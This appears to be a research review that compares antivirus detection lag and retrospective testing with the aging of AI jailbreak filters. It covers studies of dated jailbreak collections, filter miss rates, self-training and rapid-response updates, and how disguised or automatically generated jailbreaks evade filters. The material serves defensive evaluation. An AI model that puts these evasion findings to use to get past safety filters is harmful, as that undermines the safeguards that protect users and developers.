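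The time products take to detect half of the samples is easier to compare, because it doesn't depend on the samples that take longest to detect. In Lastline's and Morath's studies, detection passed 50% within the first day. In Cyveillance's study, it took about 11 days to reach 50%, if detection rose steadily between the measurements on day 8 and day 15. In Damballa's, it took less than a day if CIO's figure is right, and between a day and a week if Kerner's is.

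The end of the 30-day curve from Botacin and colleagues is less reliable than the rest. They drew the curve only for samples that at least one product detected on day 30, so it had to reach 100%. It also rises from about 65% to 100% in the last week, and none of the other studies shows a similar late jump. When they compared average detection rates on the first and last days, they found increases of no more than 10%. The slow middle of the curve agrees with other work, but the 29 days to full detection reflect the length of the study more than the performance of the products.

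Recent tests suggest that antivirus products still miss a large share of new malware. A team at the South Korean university KAIST tested nine installed products every quarter from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, using malware it had gathered over the preceding three months. KAIST CSRC's *Is antivirus software actually getting better* (2026) reports that the products caught around 50% of malicious downloads in 2024 and more than 70% in 2025. The team measured detection rates rather than lag, but the products still missed more than a quarter of the samples, many of which were probably weeks old when tested.

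### When the clock starts

AV-Test started timing when a worm first appeared in MessageLabs' e-mail traffic. Botacin and colleagues started when they collected a sample. Carbon Black started when one vendor had detected a sample, so if every vendor missed a sample for a month, that month would not count towards the measured delay.

Malware can circulate for far longer before anybody has a sample than antivirus products then take to detect it. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) estimated this earlier period for attacks that exploited software flaws before their public disclosure. They started with known flaws, found the malicious files that Symantec's signatures had linked to each one, and searched records from 11 million computers for the first download of those files. For 18 flaws, the first download came before the disclosure, by between 19 days and 30 months,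 with an average of 312 days.

That figure measures the time until someone disclosed the flaw, not until a product detected the malware, so it isn't signature lag. It is also a lower bound, because the download records began in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Vendors seldom get samples from attacks this small, which may account for part of the long tail. But Conficker, a worm that used one of the 18 flaws, infected about 370,000 computers over more than two months without detection.

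The same antivirus product scores higher when testers use older samples. Rick Moy, the president of NSS Labs, told Krebs on Security that his company tested at "zero hour", while others usually tested days, weeks or months after the malware had reached the internet. To measure the effect of sample age, Oberheide and colleagues updated ten products once, at the end of their collection year, and ran them on samples of different ages. On average, a single product detected 82% of the whole year's samples but only 52% of those from the last day.

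Studies that use VirusTotal may also shorten the lag they measure. VirusTotal shares the files it receives with antivirus vendors, so submitting a new sample can alert the vendors whose response time is being measured. Damballa avoided part of this problem by not reporting its malware samples to vendors, although its customers did send vendors infected files.

### How the choice of samples changes the result

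Antivirus vendors can be expected to detect outbreak worms fastest, because thousands of customers send in copies and vendors have a strong incentive to respond quickly. Random samples include malware that few customers ever encounter. This difference probably explains most of the gap between the detection times of hours that AV-Test reported and the days or weeks in later studies.

Botacin and colleagues show that the choice of samples also strongly affects detection rates. They first built collections the way they say most commercial tests do, with equal numbers from each malware family and only standard program files. Detection rates were at least 98% on Windows, Linux and Android. They then separated the Windows results by family and file type. The products were much better at detecting Trojans, which pose as harmless programs, than malware that steals from bank accounts. The products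 also detected standard program files more often than scripts and Java files.

These differences matter for users in a particular country. The researchers compared a worldwide collection, 65% of which was Trojans, with one from a Brazilian incident-response team, 75% of which was banking malware in many file formats. The products detected less of the Brazilian collection and responded to it more slowly. It took four days for at least one product to detect about 55% of the samples in the worldwide collection, but 21 days in the Brazilian one. A Brazilian user who chose the winner of a global test might therefore get worse protection than from a product with a lower overall score.

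In both collections, malicious web pages were harder to detect than malicious programs. The researchers attribute this to phishing pages, which trick visitors into giving something away. A phishing page may contain no harmful code, so the antivirus product has to interpret its message, which is often in the visitor's own language.

KAIST's results also vary by file type. In 2025 the products blocked about 90% of ransomware and executable files at the download stage, but only about half of malicious documents. An average over all three depends on how many documents the testers include.

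### One product or all of them

The first vendor to detect a sample can be far ahead of the last. In Lastline's study, samples that no engine detected on the first day were first detected after two days on average. Yet after two months, a third of the engines still missed many samples. The lag for the same malware can therefore be two days or more than two months, depending on which engine is measured.

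Oberheide and colleagues measured the gap by combining products. A single product detected 52% of day-old samples on average, while the ten together detected 88%. For samples up to a week old, adding a second product raised the average from 59.6% to 77.6%, and each further product added less. Other vendors had therefore already detected most of what a single vendor missed.

Vendors can narrow this gap by sharing what they find. Damballa's chief technology officer credited signature sharing for the rise in detection from 30% to 72% within a week, and Morath found signs that some engines share signatures. But sharing was far from complete. At the end of Botacin and colleagues' 30-day observation period, only about 10% of the products detected every sample that at least one product had caught.

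For someone with one antivirus product, the lag of a typical single product is a better guide than the time until the first vendor, or every vendor, detects a sample. The time to first detection is too optimistic, and a single neglected engine can extend the time to universal detection by months. Single-product lag is also a closer match for AI, where users depend on their own developer's repairs.

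### VirusTotal and installed products

Researchers can use VirusTotal to scan thousands of files a day with dozens of engines, but those engines are often cut-down command-line versions. They may lack the installed product's behaviour monitoring and cloud lookup, so the installed product may block a file that the same vendor's engine misses on VirusTotal.

Botacin and colleagues checked their VirusTotal results by installing products from ESET, Kaspersky and Symantec. The products detected some samples as soon as the researchers copied them to the test machine. When the researchers scanned the files manually, detection rates were a little higher than on VirusTotal, but the differences between types of malware remained. These results broadly support the VirusTotal detection rates, but they don't confirm the lag measurements, because the researchers did not repeat the 30 days of rescans on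 installed products.

Tests of installed products also have problems. KAIST's team had to discard one product's first results after learning that the product checked downloads only if File Explorer had placed them in the Downloads folder. When the team also ran malware, the products stopped it less than half as often as they caught downloads, so monitoring behaviour doesn't necessarily make up for a missing signature.

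### Sellers measuring rivals

Cyveillance, Carbon Black, Lastline and Damballa had something to sell to customers who had lost confidence in antivirus software. NSS Labs had a different interest, because it published its graphs without identifying the product behind each line and sold that information.

Randy Abrams of ESET, an antivirus vendor that also had an interest in the results, called Cyveillance's report "a textbook example of how to do anti-malware testing fundamentally wrong." He argued that 1,708 files were too few when ESET was seeing about 200,000 new samples a day. That objection is weak, because a random sample of 1,708 gives a detection rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, however large the total. A better objection was that Cyveillance had not examined what the files did, and had discarded every file that fewer than three antivirus companies detected. If three products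 wrongly flagged a harmless file, it stayed in the test, and products that correctly ignored it were counted as having missed malware. The rule also removed malware that almost every product missed, so it could have raised or lowered the measured detection rate.

Damballa's samples raise a similar question, because the company may have counted a file as malware only once the products had detected it. It started with suspicious files, and four products eventually detected 100% of the malware among them. That rule would make a perfect score on such a large set easier to explain, but neither news account describes how Damballa decided which files were malware.

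David Harley, also of ESET, said that Carbon Black's method had several drawbacks that made its conclusions potentially misleading. With only 84 samples, a percentage could be off by about 11 points by chance. Harley also objected to NSS Labs ranking products by a method it had not fully explained, but he accepted that the industry missed a lot of malware. An initial detection rate of 50% to 60% sounded realistic to him.

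Harley's estimate is a useful check because he worked for a vendor and had no reason to make antivirus software look bad. Lastline's 51%, Morath's 60% and the 52% that Oberheide and colleagues found for day-old samples are all close to it. Cyveillance's 18% is much lower. HotHardware's *Antivirus Software from Major Players Offer Relatively Ineffective Protection* reports an even lower figure from the security company Imperva, which found that scanners immediately caught fewer than 5% of newly created viruses. Commercial interest may have influenced the choice of samples in these two studies, but Lastline is also a seller, and its figure agrees with independent ones.

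### Detections that products lose

All these measurements end the lag at detection, but a product can later stop detecting the same malware, which researchers call a regression. In the rescans by Botacin and colleagues, every product had regressions. More than half of the Windows programs had a regression in at least one product during the 30 days. By the last day, more than 90% of these programs were detected by as many products as on any earlier day. The losses could still be sudden. Detection of the worldwide samples fell by about 4% between day 11 and day 12.

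Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes*, followed 2,185 samples on 46 VirusTotal engines for 135 days. The samples came from honeypots, which are decoy computers that appear to have security flaws. Six engines had no regressions, meaning they never stopped detecting a sample they had previously detected. MicroWorld's eScan had 21,494 regressions across 2,023 samples, so it lost and regained detection of each affected sample more than ten times on average. Trend Micro's HouseCall had one of the ten best overall detection rates, but it still stopped detecting 537 samples at some point.

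The researchers could see only the engines' output, so they had to guess at the causes of the regressions. A vendor may withdraw a signature because it causes false alarms, or replace several signatures with a more general one to speed up scanning. If the vendor doesn't test the new set on old malware before release, it won't notice that the engine no longer detects some of it. For three engines, regressions tended to occur on the same days as changes in the names the engine gave to malware (correlation of 0.7 or higher), which fits this explanation. But one of the three had only nine regressions, so its correlation is weak evidence.

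Another part of an installed product might have blocked some of the malware that these engines stopped detecting. Counting protection from a vendor's first successful update can still make the unprotected period look shorter than it was. Morath's detection rate fell slightly after peaking on day 20, and a study that counted each sample as solved from its first detection would have missed that decline.

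## How well an unchanged antivirus product detects later malware

Signature lag describes antivirus products that vendors keep updating. An AI safety evaluation covers one fixed version of a system, so it is more like a retrospective test, in which an antivirus product gets no updates while virus writers keep producing new malware.

### Freezing a product and waiting

The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives ran many of these tests. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2010* (2010), it stopped updating the products on 16 August, then collected 23,237 samples of widespread malware that first appeared between 17 and 24 August. The laboratory scanned these samples with the outdated products, disconnected from the internet and mostly on their highest detection settings, and counted what each product missed. It took its false-alarm results from its August scan of clean files.

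G DATA detected the most malware, 62%, and PC Tools the least, 37%. The median for the 15 products was 56%, so a typical product missed 44% of the malware from the eight days after its last update. Five vendors, including McAfee and Trend Micro, chose not to appear in the report. If they expected poor results, the market as a whole did worse than these 15 products.

The false alarms matter because a product can detect more malware simply by flagging more files. Panda detected 61% of the malware, almost as much as G DATA, but flagged 98 clean files compared with G DATA's 15.

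Cloud lookup gives an antivirus product the vendor's latest knowledge, so the product has to be disconnected to stay unchanged during a test of how it ages. Some critics thought this unfair to products that relied on the cloud. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) called that objection a "marketing excuse", because some of those products still missed many of the samples months later.

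A test that only scans files understates protection, since some products can recognise malware by its behaviour without an update. In AV-Comparatives' *Single Product Test* (2008), a new Kaspersky product automatically blocked about two thirds of the samples from a retrospective test when the samples first ran. In 2012, the testers ran the samples that scanning had missed on 11 products whose vendors had agreed to this extra test. PC Tools' score rose from 53% to 82%, but four of the 11 products did not improve.

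Testing on widespread malware probably also lowers the scores. According to AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test February 2011* (2011), malware that products block in advance seldom becomes widespread, so the samples over-represent malware that got through.

### One day, one week and four weeks after the last update

The table compares the 2010 and 2012 results with those in AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014).

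| Last update | Malware first seen | Samples | Detected by scanning | Detected with behaviour blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 August 2010 | 17–24 August | 23,237 | 37–62%, median 56% | Not tested |
| 1 March 2012 | Around 2 March | 4,138 | 47–95%, median 80% | 51–97% for 11 products |
| 7 March 2014 | Shortly afterwards | 1,200 | No separate figure | 57–98%, median 84% |

The large rise in scores may overstate how much products improved at detecting new malware, because the tests also became easier. In 2012 AV-Comparatives collected malware for only about a day, because vendors were updating their products more often, and used one sample of each variant. The laboratory said both changes raised the scores. If a product misses a program that has 100 near-identical copies, the old method could count 100 misses, while the new one counts one.

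Eleven products were in both the 2010 and 2012 tests, and their scanning scores rose by 14 to 34 percentage points. Some of that increase probably came from testing products a day after their last update instead of up to eight days after. But the sampling had also changed, and vendors had 18 months to improve their products, so the two tests can't show how much detection falls in a week.

A better comparison tests the same product with the same method and varies only the age of its last update. *Against Unknown Viruses, Avira AntiVir the Winner For Now*, a Slashdot post by KingofGnG, gives one such result from AV-Comparatives' 2008 tests. Avira, the best of 16 products, detected 71% of new malware in the first week and 67% after the fourth. If the 67% covers all four weeks and each week had the same number of samples, Avira detected about 66% in weeks two to four.

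Avira missed 29% of new malware in the first week, and its miss rate rose by only about five percentage points over the next three weeks. Most of the drop in detection was between malware the vendor had already seen and malware it hadn't. These figures cover one product over one month, and the best product may have aged more slowly than the others.

Virus Bulletin, a magazine that also certifies antivirus products, ran a similar test called RAP, for "reactive and proactive". According to the magazine's *11 out of 26 anti-virus products fail VB100 certification* (2009), testers ran each vendor's submitted product on four sets of malware. Three sets came from the three weeks before submission and showed how quickly the vendor had reacted to new malware. The fourth came from the week after submission, so only that set showed how well an unchanged product detected later malware.

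A product can have a high overall RAP score despite weak results on the fourth and newest set. For example, a product that detects 95% of each older set and 55% of the newest averages 85%. Microsoft reported that scores in the April 2009 test ranged from 8.0% to 94.7% and that its two products scored 80%. The following month, Microsoft scored 60% in AV-Comparatives' retrospective test, which used only new malware, and still came second.

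Both laboratories eventually stopped running these tests. The latest one in AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* is from 2015. Virus Bulletin intended RAP to measure how well a product keeps up with new threats after losing its internet connection, and its *VB100 methodology* explains that the test had become less relevant over the years.

### The WildList and near-perfect scores

Products did far better on malware that their vendors already had. The researcher Joe Wells created the WildList to record which viruses were in the wild. According to Cyren, a security company with its own WildList reporter, a sample had to replicate and come from a real customer. If two or more reporters submitted the same sample, it went on the following month's list.

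For years, a product that missed anything on the WildList could fail Virus Bulletin's VB100 certification. In *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, Seltzer (2008) recalls the "widespread derision" that Microsoft's OneCare received when it failed a WildList test in 2007.

Vendors had several advantages in these tests. They supplied most of the samples, and Seltzer reports that many in the industry considered the listed malware outdated. They could also see the list before the test. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 April 2009* (2009), the January 2009 list came out on 19 February, which gave developers five days to check their products against it before the 24 February deadline. They had longer in 2013, when the testers fixed the malware sets on 26 June but used the latest updates when certification began in mid-July, leaving what Virus Bulletin's *VB100 comparative review on Windows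 7 Pro* (2013) calls "ample time to ensure full coverage".

Enex TestLab (2011) adds another possible explanation. Many people in the industry suspected that vendors held back samples until their own products could detect them, which would give those vendors an advantage over their rivals. Enex offers no proof of this.

Products sometimes failed, including 11 of the 26 in one 2009 VB100 test. AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* suggests that they usually failed because certification had other requirements, such as raising no false alarms.

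Antivirus products tend to score higher on a fixed collection of malware once vendors have the samples. AV-Comparatives sent vendors the files their products had missed in a September test, then repeated the test 100 days later. *Vendors’ reaction to undetected malware samples* reports that many products then detected the whole collection and six others detected between 99.2% and 99.9%. The vendors had fixed specific misses, so these scores provide almost no evidence of how well the products detected malware that appeared after September.

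As early as 1999, Bontchev's *The WildList* criticised the list for problems that included slow reporting and a bias towards new viruses. Participants at a 2007 testing workshop in Reykjavik agreed almost unanimously that the list was no longer useful for measuring how well a product protects its users, according to Virus Bulletin (2007). Harley and Lee's *Call of the WildList* gives three common objections: the list covered only self-replicating malware, which had become a small part of all malware; checking a sample before listing it took too long; and WildList participants had access to the test set.

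Virus Bulletin's *The wild WildList* (2007) defends the list, arguing that a clear standard had improved detection across the industry and that a vendor had to share samples with others to do well. This is a reasonable case for a minimum standard, since a vendor that can't detect last month's known viruses has a serious problem, but it doesn't show that the score predicts how well a product will detect later malware. The VB100 certification kept the WildList as a minimum standard, and Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* has testers use it together with a second list of current threats.

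Anthropic's 99.7% result on known jailbreak methods is closer to a WildList score than to a retrospective test score, because the methods existed before the test.

### Detectors that learned from the future

Researchers have also measured how machine-learning malware detectors age, over years instead of weeks. Like AI safety classifiers, these detectors learn from labelled examples.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, found that many published scores for these detectors were too high because researchers had ignored dates when dividing their data. They retested two well-known Android detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags):

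F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is one minus the false negative rate.

Researchers often test a detector by cross-validation. They divide the apps at random into groups, for example ten, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, and repeat this until every group has been used for testing. The detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 this way. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

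Random groups inflate the score because malware comes in families of similar programs. The training data will probably include at least one member of every family, even families that first appeared in 2016. A detector in real use at the end of 2014 would have had no examples of those.

Test results can also be misleading when the harmless apps come from one period and the malicious apps from another. If Android gained a new programming function between the two periods, the detector can separate the groups by checking for that function. It will then seem good at finding malware when it has only learned to tell old apps from new ones.

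The proportion of malware in the test also affects the score. A version of DREBIN trained on apps that were 90% malware scored 0.45 when 10% of the test apps were malicious, roughly the real proportion, and 0.94 when 90% were. Its recall was the same in both tests, but the second had far fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic proportion of malware.

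### Area under time

To measure decay, the researchers calculate a detector's score for each month after training and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call area under time (AUT). For *N* monthly scores *f*(1) to *f*(*N*),

AUT = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × the sum of [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] / 2, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1.

A detector with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1.

Suppose a detector scores 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 in its first four months. Its AUT is the mean of the averages of neighbouring months (0.80, 0.65 and 0.55), which is 0.67. A second detector scores 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.64. Its neighbouring averages are 0.69, 0.67 and 0.65, so its AUT is also 0.67. The first detector is much better in month one but worse by month four, so anyone deciding how long to rely on a test result needs the monthly scores as well as the AUT.

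Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector. DREBIN was better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so someone choosing between them from a release-day test would have picked the one that did worse over two years without updates.

Most of the errors were misses. DREBIN missed roughly 52% of the malware (AUT for recall 0.48), MaMaDroid 80% (0.20) and the deep-learning detector 47% (0.53). Precision held up better, with an AUT of 0.75 to 0.78. Training MaMaDroid on a higher proportion of malware raised its AUT for F1 from 0.32 to 0.53, but its false alarms over the two years rose from 274 to 4,160. Someone who tracked only the false negative rate would have seen the detector age more slowly but not the additional false alarms.

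### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of measurement to 12 years. They collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, which had too few usable apps. They trained six kinds of detector on the 2013 apps and tested them on later ones. The scores below are for detectors that examined an app's files without running it.

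| Test apps | F1 across the six detectors |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 | 0.89–0.92 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.39–0.44 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.28–0.36 |

As with Avira, performance fell fastest at first, but here the fast decline lasted years instead of days. The detectors still did well on the next year's apps, whereas DREBIN had an AUT of only 0.58 over the two years after its training. The two studies used different proportions of malware, which affects F1, so neither gives a general rate of decay.

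The scores behind the averages also varied widely between years. For 2016–2017 the standard deviation was about 0.3, almost as large as the scores themselves. Detection did not always get worse with time. One detector that combined several kinds of information about each app scored 0.40 on apps from 2016–2017 and 0.48 on apps from 2018–2025.

Part of the fall may come from the threshold at which a detector labels an app malicious. Kamol and colleagues also report how often a detector rates a random malicious app as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. For one of the six detectors, this figure fell from 98% in 2014 to 82% in 2016–2017 and was 84% in 2018–2025. Over the same periods, its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.40 and then 0.36. The detector could still rank apps fairly well, so a new threshold might have recovered some of the lost performance without retraining.

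Changes in harmless apps also caused drift. Compared with 2013's apps, each year's harmless apps had changed more than its malicious ones, especially in how their code was organised. Android had changed, and ordinary developers had adapted their apps to it. A detector's accuracy figures can therefore go out of date even if attackers do nothing new.

### How much updating helps

Even a little retraining slows the decline. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN with correct labels for the 1% of each month's apps that it classified with the least confidence. This took 709 labels over two years and raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it to 0.82, still below the 0.91 from cross-validation. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

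Over longer periods, the retraining method matters a great deal. Kamol and colleagues tried two methods with up to 400 new labels a month. With the better one, F1 was 0.96 in 2014, 0.87 in 2016–2017 and 0.71 in 2018–2025. With the other, it fell from 0.92 to 0.52 and then to 0.21, which is worse than the detectors that nobody had updated.

These experiments make updating look easier than it is. *CITADEL* (2025) estimates that more than 300,000 new Android malware samples appear each month and that human analysts can review about 80 a day, or less than 1% of the total. At that rate, 400 labels would take five days, which is manageable, but getting correct labels in time is harder. Antivirus vendors may need weeks to agree on a new variant, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose apps that were at least two years old because vendors' verdicts take about a year to settle. Their detectors therefore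 trained each month on labels that would not yet have been available. A detector in real use would have to wait for those labels, so signature lag also limits how quickly a machine-learning detector can adapt.

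## How jailbreak filters and attack collections age

AI safety classifiers probably age much like the Android malware detectors. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared jailbreak detectors to antivirus software and measured how quickly one got worse without updates. Collections of jailbreaks also age, because many old attacks fail on newer models, so a test that reuses them can make a model look safer than it is.

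### Nine months without an update

Piet and colleagues needed dated jailbreaks, but privacy rules keep AI companies from sharing their users' prompts. The researchers instead used JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. The Internet Archive had saved the site's data 188 times between February and December 2023. After removing jailbreaks that needed several turns of conversation or had no blank for inserting a request, the researchers had 76 left, all of them universal jailbreaks.

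They dated each jailbreak from the day it received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), which they took as the day it went viral. They then drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day of the ten months. About half the draws imitated novices, who use whatever is popular, so a jailbreak's chance of selection was proportional to its votes. The other half imitated experienced users, who follow trends, so the chance was proportional to how fast its votes were rising.

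This produced 3,000 attacks. The researchers added about 900 from other websites after checking them by hand, and put a different harmful request in each blank. For comparison, they used 19,650 harmless requests that people had sent to a chatbot during the same months.

A detector based on a small Llama model was trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1%, it missed 2.5% of attacks in the last month. How much a filter seems to age therefore depends on how many false alarms its operator will accept.

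The 5.5% is approximate because it comes from a single run. Across ten training runs, the detector's miss rate over the whole period averaged 4.2%, give or take two percentage points.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 1,000 of them, and such a low rate is difficult to maintain. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a different kind of detector to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. It flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the model it was protecting. Piet and colleagues' harmless prompts came from real users, which makes their figure more credible, but a deployed filter may need a new threshold whenever its users change.

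### Repeated attacks and unfamiliar ones

A miss rate of 5.5% after nine months can't be compared directly with the 44% for a typical antivirus product in AV-Comparatives' 2010 test, because that test used only new malware, while most of the attacks in JailbreaksOverTime are repeats. Its 3,000 attacks were drawn from 76 templates, so each template appears about 39 times on average. A template that was popular in the first month could still appear in the last.

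The researchers also tried two kinds of attack that were not in their data. In both, a program searches automatically for text that gets past a model's training. Even a detector they had kept retraining caught only 12% of one kind and 9% of the other.

Those results suggest how the 5.5% might arise. If a share *s* of attacks is unfamiliar, and the detector misses a share *m*₁ of familiar attacks and *m*₂ of unfamiliar ones, its false negative rate is

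(1 − *s*) × *m*₁ + *s* × *m*₂.

A filter's age in months matters less than how many attackers have switched to unfamiliar attacks. Suppose a filter misses 0.2% of familiar attacks and 88% of unfamiliar ones. If about 6% of attacks are unfamiliar, it misses 5.5% of all attacks. If attackers switched until half of their attacks were unfamiliar, which could happen within a week, it would miss 44%.

Real filters could age faster than this one. People wrote all the jailbreaks in the dataset by hand in 2023, and each works in a single message. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it, whereas virus writers know about antivirus products and try to evade them.

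No published study appears to have repeated the measurement on dated attacks from 2025 or 2026. The closest results compare familiar with unfamiliar attacks but don't measure change over time. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard, a widely used filter from Meta, blocked 72% of plainly unsafe prompts. When the researchers disguised the same requests in three ways new to the filter, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of them.

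### A filter that labels its own training data

Piet and colleagues then tried to keep the detector current without paying people to label any prompts beyond the first month's. Each week the current detector labelled that week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers added the prompts and labels to the training data and trained a new detector for the following week.

Over the whole period, this self-training cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better. Self-training also doesn't require waiting for reliable labels, a delay that holds back malware detectors.

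Retraining a jailbreak detector on its own labels works only while new attacks resemble old ones. When the detector correctly labels a slightly unfamiliar jailbreak, the next version learns from that example and can recognise something a little further from the original. But if it labels a new attack as harmless, the next version learns the mistake. Universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough in 2023 for this method to work.

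Self-training could also make the detector worse. When people had labelled only the first week of data, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.0% for a detector that was never retrained. Self-training every two months instead of weekly raised the miss rate to 3.7%.

Even with a full month of human labels, retraining the detector on only the half of the data it was least sure about gave a miss rate of 2.2%, slightly worse than not retraining it. Training on uncertain examples had helped the Android detector DREBIN, but DREBIN's researchers supplied correct labels for them. A detector's own labels are least reliable where it is least certain, so training on those examples repeats many of its errors.

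### Recognising a jailbreak by what it does

Piet and colleagues built a second system, which they call active monitoring, for attacks unlike any earlier ones. It resembles the antivirus technique of running a suspect program in an emulator.

When a model gives a harmful answer, the system uses a language model to separate the user's prompt into the suspected jailbreak and the request it carried. The system then combines the suspected jailbreak with each of ten other requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

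Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. The self-trained detector did better on the same dataset. But on the two automated attacks, active monitoring caught 79% and 51% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

The system acts only after the model has answered, so it can't prevent the first successful use of a jailbreak, but it can shorten the time before a developer notices one. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm with a similar purpose, which goes off when incoming attacks as a group no longer resemble those from known sources.

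### Updating a filter from a few examples

After a developer notices a jailbreak, the filter has to learn to block it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter can do this from a single example. For each of six kinds of attack, they gave a language model one successful example, and the model made up to 1,000 attempts to imitate it with other harmful requests. They then trained a filter on the imitations and on harmless prompts.

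The success rate fell more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the filter had not seen. Much of the drop came from the imitations. Without them, 12% of attacks succeeded on average across both groups, compared with about 1.3% with them.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns that matched the known examples, an approach similar to antivirus signatures. With only one example of each attack, the patterns cut the success of similar attacks more than 15-fold. The patterns lost more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained filter did, much as a byte signature fails when a copycat edits a virus.

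The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. It measured how well repairs worked, not how long a company would take to make them. Peng and colleagues warned that fast repair may not be enough if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives repair times for a filter in commercial use. Sangfor, a Chinese security company where two of the authors work, has used the paper's automated update system since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming and describing a new threat. Language models then take five hours to write about 4,000 training examples and three hours to check them, and training takes six hours. The whole process takes 16 hours, or 24 if the new filter needs another round of training. Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat.

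Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the training examples handled poorly. Like Kaspersky's 33 minutes for the Santy worm, the 16 hours are close to a best case. The count starts once staff have at least 30 examples of the threat, and it leaves out the time taken to notice the problem and the final review before release.

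Ming and colleagues' results also show how much each update helped against later threats. The table gives the filter's F1 score on six of the threats, in the order Sangfor dealt with them.

| New threat | Original filter | Just before the update for this threat | Just after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
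| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Five updates for other threats raised the filter's score on mathematical notation by 0.11, and the update for mathematical notation itself added another 0.28. Constant updating kept the filter effective against earlier threats but helped only modestly with the next one. The researchers chose threats that had got past the filter, so the low scores don't describe its performance on ordinary traffic.

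The original filter caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, but some of the low scores came from false alarms. It caught 97% of harmful role-play requests and also blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests.

Updating a filter for one attack can also weaken it against another. Tehabsim and colleagues found this when they changed their detectors' reference examples, and antivirus products have shown similar regressions. Sangfor largely avoided the problem by retraining on all its earlier threats each time, and its scores on those threats never fell by more than 0.02.

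Another approach is to train the filter on jailbreaks before real attackers find them. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter that trains continuously against a program that devises new jailbreaks. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks. Like the WildList in antivirus testing, though, these benchmarks are fixed, so they can't show how well the filter would do against next year's attacks.

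### Old attacks on newer models

Developers train new models to resist known jailbreaks, so a published collection of attacks gradually stops finding weaknesses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*JailMeter*, 2026) measured this by applying 11 published attacks to 60 harmful questions and sending the resulting prompts to four Llama and eight GPT models. Earlier papers had counted success in different ways, so the researchers built a grader that removes the irrelevant parts of an answer and counts a success only if the rest fully answers the question.

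The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within a model family. Huang and colleagues attribute this to better safety training. Another explanation is possible, because they used Llama-2 or GPT-4o-mini whenever an attack needed a model to generate its prompts, and a prompt automatically tuned to one model may fail on another that is no safer. Some small models also resisted attacks because they could not follow the complicated instructions, which is little evidence of better safety training.

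In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested old and new attacks separately. A search program evolved a new collection of attacks for each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, and Mitra then replayed each collection on the other three.

Fresh attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time, depending on the model, while replayed attacks succeeded 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. On Gemma 4, the newest model, fresh attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time and replayed ones at most 2.8%. A tester with only the older collections would have underestimated a determined attacker's success rate by a factor of at least four.

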